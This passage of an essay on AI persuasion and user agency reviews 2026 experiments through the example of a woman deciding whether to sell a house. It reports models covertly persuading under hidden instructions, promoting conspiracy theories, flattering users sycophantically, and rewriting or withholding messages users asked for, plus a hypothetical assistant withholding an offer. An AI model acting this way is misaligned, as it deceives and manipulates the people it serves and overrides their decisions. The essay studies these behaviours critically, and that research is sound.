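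Withholding the offer is worse than any of these. Suppose the buyer's message reached the assistant first, and the assistant said nothing until the deadline had passed because it predicted that Ines would accept too hastily. Its silence deceived her and deprived her of the fact she most needed. Unlike Mill's bystander at the unsafe bridge, the assistant had time to warn her. Tsai's conditions don't cover this case because the assistant offered her no reasons, but withholding the offer is plainly paternalism of the older kind.

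The test of later approval might still excuse what the assistant did. Ines could be living happily in the house at seventy, but if nobody had told her about the offer, her happiness would not show whether she approved. Even if she learned the truth and was grateful, she would be grateful for how her life had turned out, and the assistant would still have made a decision she had never delegated to it.

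## What experiments show about AI's power to change minds

How careful an assistant must be when arguing with Ines depends partly on how likely she is to change her mind. Researchers have studied this mainly using political questions and conspiracy theories. They ask people for their views, have an AI argue with them, and ask again. None of these experiments involved a decision as large as selling a family house. But some measured how fast the AI wrote, how many claims it made and how long its influence lasted, which would all matter to her tonight.

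### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether AI could out-argue skilled people. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whose minds the persuaders tried to change. The researchers first published the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

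In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

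The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters also picked the policies themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online research panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
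| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each human persuader was in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average. Among people who began opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

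In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

The participants were paid volunteers exchanging text messages with strangers. The platform also stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them down. A sister whom Ines trusts, talking to her in person, might well be more persuasive than a champion debater she has never met.

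### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace. This version lost the AI's lead but still did as well as the coached debaters, the best-prepared humans in the study. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

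The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

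The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from length and delay, so they can't say exactly how the number of claims affects persuasion. Each claim might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or it might make the case look strong.

If a conversation lasts 14 minutes and contains 37 claims, a new claim arrives about every 23 seconds. Hardly anyone could check claims at that rate, let alone decide how much each one should count. The AI had to wait for a reply before it wrote again, and people could take up to four minutes before the platform ended the conversation, so the AI didn't rush anyone directly. But a person who paused to think about one claim still had several others to consider in the same message.

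The experiment doesn't show that a pause between messages would be enough to protect Ines. The restricted AI wrote less and more slowly, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from having more time and how much from having less to read. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of counterarguments. But they note that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effects did not fade faster than those of the human persuaders.

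Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong its arguments were, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their enjoyment and their sense of being understood fell by about half as much. It is hard to know how much real learning they lost, because false claims contributed as much as true ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

Ines's assistant could reduce the problem by starting with the two or three facts most likely to affect her decision, saying where each came from, and giving her the rest when she asks. She would have access to the same information but would choose how much to take in at once. The experiments didn't test an assistant that works this way.

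### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again. For the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the fourth experiment received another £1 to keep or donate about four and a half months after their conversation, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

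The follow-up doesn't show why people moved back toward their earlier views. They may have thought the arguments over and rejected them, heard the other side in the meantime, or forgotten the conversation. Reflection corrected the AI's influence only in the first case. Someone who forgot the conversation might have kept her new view if she had remembered the reasons for it.

The decay is little comfort to someone with a deadline. Ines can accept the offer in a minute, and she can't undo the sale once the argument no longer convinces her.

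Her opinion may not be the best thing to measure, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, compared the effects of 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to act, for instance by signing a petition. How much people said they had learned strongly predicted the change in attitudes but did not predict action. So an assistant that tested badly at changing people's opinions about selling could still be good at getting them to press "accept".

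### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a topic with an AI that tries to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

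For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted in naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

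| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ, which lets researchers compare results from different scales. In standard deviations, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. The one-point change in support for the monthly payment was small enough to be due to chance.

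Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen it because it relates to jobs, money and automation, and they expected nearly everyone to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics on the home page for all users. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention, but the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

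Low exposure can't be the whole explanation. Even for people to whom the chatbot did argue its side, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Some users' habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue as others' did, but those users didn't change their minds any more than the others. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some users had last seen a covert argument weeks before their views were measured. Effects faded substantially in the British experiments, so the delay probably makes the gap look larger than it would if both effects had been measured equally soon.

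The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to shift opinion quietly on a subject its users rarely mention. Users with the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

It is much weaker evidence about Ines. She has been talking to her assistant about the house all evening, so every message gives the assistant a chance to return to the same point. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test before the main one that is closer to her situation. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. That is roughly half the effect of the open argument and five times the effect of the covert mentions.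 Velez and colleagues also deliberately kept their covert instruction mild and did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The experiments most favourable to AI persuasion concern conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. In trials published in 2024, people chose a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with an AI, which substantially reduced their belief for at least two months. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 American adults, designed to find out why these conversations worked.

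Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI that argued against it, and rated their belief again. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| The AI argued with evidence, as in the 2024 trials | 10.9 |
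| It had instructions to inform people, not to persuade them | 11.6 |
| It kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence, in which the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, was reliably weaker than the first. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Of those who initially leaned towards the theory, 23% leaned against it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated chat. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about four-fifths of the effect of the full conversation.

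Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI works mainly by giving people relevant, well-reasoned evidence against the theory. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to correct mistakes like Ines's about the inheritance tax. The experiment also suggests that the assistant can be brief. The short replies used about half as many words as the standard ones and a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. This may not conflict with the British finding that more claims persuade better, because the short conversations still averaged about 18 claims, more than the slowed-down AI made in the British study. The experiment could also have missed a moderate loss from brevity, since it was large enough to detect only differences of more than about half the main effect.

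The effect that lasted two months looks more durable than the effects in the British experiments, which declined steeply, but the British follow-up came much later, so the results may be compatible. Corrections of fact may also last longer than changes of opinion about policy. Someone who learns how the flag on the moon stayed up has no reason to return to her old explanation, while someone who comes to support a tax policy keeps hearing arguments against it.

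### Talking people into them

The same method can also promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI that was allowed to lie then argued either for or against it.

In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour, a difference small enough to be chance. The standard version was about as willing to promote conspiracy theories and about as successful. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and thought its arguments were stronger. However, belief moved by at least 40 points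 for 16% of people who heard the case against the theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour.

Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left its power to refute them nearly unchanged, at 11.0 points. Sometimes the AI started by defending a theory with accurate information and ended up arguing against it. It could still mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

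The last experiment used four models that were among the most advanced in early 2026. When the researchers told them to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The spread of results shows that whether a model will mislead people depends on how its developer builds it. Users can't count on noticing when a model misleads them.

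After the first experiment, Costello and colleagues had a second AI tell people that the first one had misled them and go through its false claims. Their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes, from researchers who knew exactly what the first AI had done. Someone misled by an assistant at home would probably have to discover it for herself.

### Warnings and track records

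Susser and colleagues argued that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. The experiments support this only partly.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 1,500 people on British policy issues and found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told beforehand that it would try to persuade them. A similar announcement made no detectable difference in conversations about conspiracy theories. The findings may not conflict, because the conspiracy experiment could have missed a modest reduction.

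Warnings seem to work better when they point to particular sentences. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Without warnings, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points in the direction the AI wanted. They moved only 3.3 points when labels during the conversation identified manipulative tactics, explained how they worked and named the aim they might serve. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their final beliefs, so Ines's confidence after a conversation would be a poor sign of whether the assistant had treated her fairly.

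A good track record also helps, if people can see it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got feedback on an assistant's earlier advice changed their answers far more often for a helpful assistant (67%) than for an unhelpful one (21%). Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant was at least as persuasive as the helpful one. Ines will probably sell this house only once, so she would need evidence from other people's sales or from independent tests to learn whether her assistant gives good advice about it.

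### Would people endorse the change?

All these experiments measure whether people changed their minds, but not whether they would approve of the change, or of how it came about, after careful thought. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test this directly.

The closest experiment is a study of shopping, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a search engine listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and let people make that choice again. The share who kept their book fell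 by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive-chatbot groups and by 1.2 points, which could be chance, in the search-engine group.

Salvi and colleagues infer too much from the fact that most people who had kept their book still wanted it. They take it to show that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction. But only about a third had kept their book, so a drop of 5 percentage points means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Some of the others had never chosen a sponsored book, so they had nothing to reconsider. And a person may prefer her book to a dollar while wishing she had picked a different one. The researchers also asked within minutes, which left little time for careful thought.

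After Smith and colleagues revealed the AI's hidden aim, people rated its advice lower and were less inclined to act on it. But they were rating the advice, so we can't tell whether they also gave up the beliefs the AI had encouraged. In the conspiracy trials, people who dropped their new beliefs did so after another AI corrected them, so the result doesn't show what they would have concluded alone. The trials also asked people to write a social media post about the theory. Hearing the case for a theory raised belief in it a good deal but made people little more willing to post in its favour. They may not have fully endorsed their new view, or they may only have worried about their reputations.

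In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of people changed their rating of a policy after using an AI designed to help them reflect on it, compared with 17.4% of a control group. The researchers don't say whether this is good or bad, because it could come from people weighing other perspectives or from the AI steering them. They are somewhat reassured that, once everyone had also discussed the policy in groups, total opinion change was no greater among those who had used the AI. Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with deliberative polls is similarly reassuring, but it concerns average opinion and can't show whether any particular person would endorse her own change of mind.

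To test this directly, researchers would have to wait a few weeks after the persuasion, then show each person her earlier view, the full conversation, a list of the false claims and the best case for the other side. After giving her time to think, they would ask whether she still held the new view and whether she approved of how she came to hold it. A second group, whom no AI had tried to persuade, would review the same material.

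Comparing the groups would be the most informative part. If persuaded people approved of their new view, but people who read the same material without being persuaded first mostly rejected that view, the persuasion probably produced the approval. If both groups reached the same view, that would be some evidence that the AI had only sped up a change that reflection would have produced anyway. Until somebody runs a test like this, an assistant that persuades Ines at eleven at night has no good evidence that she would still agree after a month's thought.

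## Influence and dependence in everyday use of assistants

In most of the persuasion experiments, the AI had instructions to change people's minds. Ines's assistant has no such instructions, but it can still influence her. If she says she is leaning towards selling and asks whether that is sensible, it may agree because its training rewarded agreement. If she asks it to write to the buyer, its wording may commit her to more than she had decided. She may be pleased with the assistant in both cases.

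### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, or whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it. A Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates.

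| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

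Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 1 in 1,300, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

When beliefs were at risk, the assistant usually endorsed something the user already thought and seldom made things up. When actions were at risk, users often asked what to say to a partner or relative and received a complete message to send. Some later wrote to the assistant things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of such regrettable actions in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048%. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the assistant.

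The ratings for values and actions depend heavily on how much a user hands over to the assistant, and much less on whether the result suits her. If Ines told the assistant to decide about the sale, the insurance and the removal firm, she would score as more at risk even if she had thought carefully about whom to trust. The rates therefore include some people who delegate wisely, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering.

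The method has other limits. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating could meet that standard even if the model confused mild with moderate. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow what users did next, and they had no comparison group to show what users would have believed without Claude. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this was because of changes in the assistant, its users, or the kinds of conversation that people rate.

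### Agreeing too readily

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them when an honest reply would serve them better. It takes deference to present judgment too far. An assistant can act on Ines's decision and still tell her she is wrong, but a sycophantic one also changes what it tells her to fit her opinion. If she leans towards selling the house, it finds reasons to sell, and if she changes her mind an hour later, it finds reasons to keep it. It doesn't follow even her present judgment if she wants an honest opinion.

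*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Even when members of an online forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

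| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| How much more "in the right" people felt after sycophantic replies | 62% and 43% | 25% |
| How much less willing they were to apologise or put things right | 28% and 21% | 10% |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI detectably changed the effect on their judgment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw such an AI but not how much it influenced them.

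Every participant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments received a reply from either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the sycophantic AI making people surer of themselves and how much from the other AI making them less sure.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who chatted with an AI to people who had no AI. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, after first saying which way they leaned. Some chatted with an ordinary AI before deciding, and it gave them 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, most of whom expected these chats to drive people with opposite leanings further apart, but the gap between their choices was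 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chat. Making the AI deliberately more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than having no AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people used the information in the replies and discounted the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Their explanation may also account for why the results differ from Cheng and colleagues'. An AI can provide information about investment that most people lack, but it has only one side's account of a quarrel. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

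Ines's decision involves both kinds of question. Even a flattering assistant could improve her estimate of the house's value, but it could also leave her too sure that she owes her cousin nothing.

### Writing in someone else's name

An assistant can also influence people by helping them write. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) studied people who wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of an issue. According to the summary in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), the model shifted both the views in people's texts and their attitudes afterwards. A writer whose attitude hasn't shifted may notice on rereading that she has written something she doesn't believe, but if her attitude has shifted too, she will probably approve of the text.

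Yang tested what happens when an assistant changes the decision itself. In an online experiment, 360 Americans managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and used an AI assistant to help write a letter supporting it. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. After another investor pulled out, the participants chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. It responded in one of six ways, five of which appear here.

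| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | – | 12% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without saying so | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the person's own earlier reason | 47% | – | 53% |
| Openly opposed acting at once | 60% | – | 40% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view first | 61% | – | 39% |

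Participants who received the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than those who received the letter they had asked for. Of the 45 who sent the altered letter, 11 said they still wanted to cancel and 34 said they wanted to suspend. Yang asked them only after they had sent it, so some of the 34 may have adopted the letter's position without weighing it. Many participants were wavering anyway, since 43% of those whose assistant complied also ended up preferring to suspend.

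The money was imaginary and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves, so people may be more careful with their own affairs. But Ines might be less careful shortly before midnight. If she told her assistant to refuse the offer and it wrote that she was "not able to accept at this stage", she might send it without noticing that the wording suggested she could accept later.

Asking permission to give a view also reduced the number of letters sent, by about as much as open opposition did. Yang considers this a reason not to ask unless the stakes are high enough. But some of the people who held back may have been right to hesitate, and the experiment can't show how many.

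### When the assistant knows the user

Yang invented the altered letter in that experiment, but real models produce similar ones. Yang had six of them advise a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. After ten rounds of conversation, the executive reversed course and asked, for example, for an email offering Alex the job back. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 of its trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote every message, so their earlier resistance was to the change of direction rather than to the request itself.

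Of the messages the six models did write, 36% contained changes the executive hadn't asked for, mostly apologetic or conciliatory wording. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies did so. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote that the plan to go public was on hold.

Yang describes this as the counterpart of sycophancy. These models gave too much weight to what the user had said before, whereas a sycophantic assistant gives too much weight to what the user has just said. Relying on earlier statements is also a crude way of acting on what the user would think after reflection, because the assistant trusts its picture of her over her instruction. That picture may be out of date, as Tomašev and colleagues feared.

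The simulated executive never explained the reversal, and a good adviser might well ask about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did, but it withheld the message until it got an answer, when it could have asked and supplied the message in the same reply. Models can supply the message without suppressing their opinions. When the executive invited further comment, nearly all of them, including GPT-5.5, offered a view based on the earlier conversation.

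Knowing about a user can also make a model more willing to challenge her. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of invented users, including details such as age, job and personality. The descriptions generally made the models more emotionally supportive. They also made the models more likely to question how the user saw her problem when she asked for personal advice, but more open to her position in debates. In longer debates, tested on only one model, the model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent argued from personal experience.

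So if Ines asks for advice, an assistant that knows her well may question her plan but give in if she argues. Giving in would sometimes be right, since her memories of the house are good evidence of what it means to her, though they have no bearing on whether she owes the tax. Kelley and Riedl's debates were about public questions such as biofuels, on which an opponent's life story should usually count for little. But their users were random combinations of traits, so the results may not apply to an assistant with years of someone's email.

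### Scores for supporting people's agency

HumanAgencyBench is the broadest test of these habits. Sturgeon and colleagues gave 25 models 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours and used another model to score the replies.

| Behaviour | Average score | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42% | Follows an unusual value of the user's, such as a love of palindromes, even at some cost in money |
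| Correcting misinformation | 40% | Points out a false statement without being asked |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% | Declines to make a major life choice for them |
| Encouraging learning | 34% | Guides the user towards an answer without giving it away |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33% | Doesn't agree to be, say, the user's partner or financial adviser |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% | Asks for the missing information that matters most |

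Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on leaving decisions to users, compared with 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Anthropic's models also supported agency most overall, but they scored worst on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%.

These differences partly reflect a disagreement about what supporting someone means. A model scores well on unusual values by following the user's present judgment, but it scores well on important decisions by refusing a request that also reflects her present judgment. An assistant that always did as it was told would do well on the first and badly on the second, so an overall average would be a poor guide to which of the three positions a model is closest to. The 468 human raters also differed in their marking, and agreed with one another less than the marking model agreed with their average.

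Four of the newest models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, all from 2025 and including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, far above most earlier models. But newer models didn't improve on every measure. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

The evidence on sycophancy is more recent. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary AI in the experiment, with no upward trend over time. Anthropic says sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

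### What a thumbs-up measures

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, often by saying they regretted it. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, since most of them apparently never found out the beliefs were false. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. The ratings also can't show whether the same users would have preferred a different reply.

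Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first still answered 81.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the four versions, they found the accuracy-first version the least respectful and the least satisfying. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version, rating it 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.26.

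Participants may have rated the accurate version lower because of its manner, which Naveed and Fain couldn't separate from its disagreement. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable. So users' approval may not push developers towards ever more flattery, though users do seem to rate assistants lower for offering less of it than they are used to.

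Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, which predicts the replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. This kind of training can't be relied on to remove such replies, though it may not cause them.

Approval in the moment is therefore a poor sign that an assistant has helped someone deliberate, whichever of the three positions one holds. A defender of present judgment gives Ines authority over the sale, but not over whether the assistant told her the truth or wrote what she had decided. Someone who wants to act on her reflected judgment can't just wait to see whether she has regrets, because people who have adopted false beliefs may stay content. And if the assistant's job is to help her think, doing it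 well may lower its ratings. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people became less confident in their opinions 13.9% of the time with the accurate version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. Losing some confidence could be a good result for someone who had been too sure.

Low ratings don't show that an assistant has helped, either. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and those who used the accurate one did not write detectably better emails. To find out whether an assistant had served Ines, a developer would do better to check whether its message to the buyer matched her decision, and whether she could have stated the best case against that decision before making it. The second check would need her consent, since she may not want her assistant to test her.

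## When societies deliberate more slowly than AI acts

So far Ines has owned the house alone, and her assistant could wake her and ask if it had to. Suppose instead that she inherited it with her brother Marco and sister Lena, and that each has an assistant. The siblings could sell the house, rent it out or keep it for the family, and they rank these options differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
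|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Sell | Let | Keep |
| Marco | Let | Keep | Sell |
| Lena | Keep | Sell | Let |

Two of the three owners prefer selling the house to letting it, two prefer letting it to keeping it, and two prefer keeping it to selling it. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. Even if all three owners have thought the matter through, there is no majority view for an assistant to follow. The result can depend on the order of voting. If they vote first between selling and letting, and then between the winner and keeping, they keep the house. If they vote first between letting and keeping, and then between the winner and selling, they sell it. An assistant that claimed to act on the family's reflected judgment would have to choose a procedure, and that choice might determine the outcome.

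Delay is also more dangerous for a group. When Ines was deciding alone, she could judge how much a delay was worth. Now Marco's assistant could sell his share to a developer while his sisters are still talking. If Lena suspects this, she has a reason to let her own assistant act first, before she knows what she wants. Companies and countries face the same pressure with far more at stake. The pressure grows as AI systems negotiate, invest and write software faster than people can discuss what the systems are doing.

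### Letting AI compete while people think

In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed a solution. He distinguished deliberation, in which people learn about the world, talk to each other and work out what they want, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to change themselves in whatever ways help them win, and to delegate to whichever AI is available first. People who deliberated carefully would delegate only when they trusted an AI's judgment more than their own. Christiano feared that AI would speed up competition until it derailed deliberation.

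Rivals could agree to stop competing until they had finished thinking, but Christiano considered that a tall order. They would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later, as well as any fighting. He preferred to *decouple* the two activities, so that competition continues but doesn't affect what people conclude. For two rivals, Alice and Bob, it would work roughly like this:

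1. Each puts an aligned AI in charge of their money and safety.
2. The AIs compete on their behalf, gathering resources and influence without committing them to any final purpose.
3. Alice and Bob, protected from the effects, take as long as they like to think and talk.
4. Once they have a clearer sense of what they want, they tell their AIs how to use what they have gathered.

People already postpone reflection to some extent when they make money first and decide later what it is for. But years of competing change people, so they are different by the time they reflect. If an AI competes on their behalf, they needn't change in that way. Eventually, their own efforts would add so little to the AI's that they would lose almost nothing by staying out of the competition.

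The plan assumes that an AI working for a patient owner can gather resources about as well as one working for a hasty owner, because it can copy any strategy that succeeds. It also assumes that the AI is aligned. If the only effective systems are misaligned, Alice's best way to compete is to empower AI that will eventually compete with her too.

Christiano's AI resembles an assistant that asks the buyer for an extension. It protects people's chance to decide without having to predict what they will decide. But it still has to guess which resources are worth having. If Lena's assistant gave up the garden for a larger share of the house, and she concluded a year later that she cared about the garden, the assistant would have closed off the option she needed. People would therefore have to give their AIs provisional answers about what they value along the way.

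He imagined people living recognisable lives during this period and changing themselves slowly, even if technology let them become much cleverer quickly. He expected that humanity might someday hand responsibility to AI systems, perhaps even to one that worked out what humans would want without consulting any of them, much as Yudkowsky had proposed. But he wanted this to wait until everyone was ready, many years after it first became possible.

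### Persuasion gets past the shield

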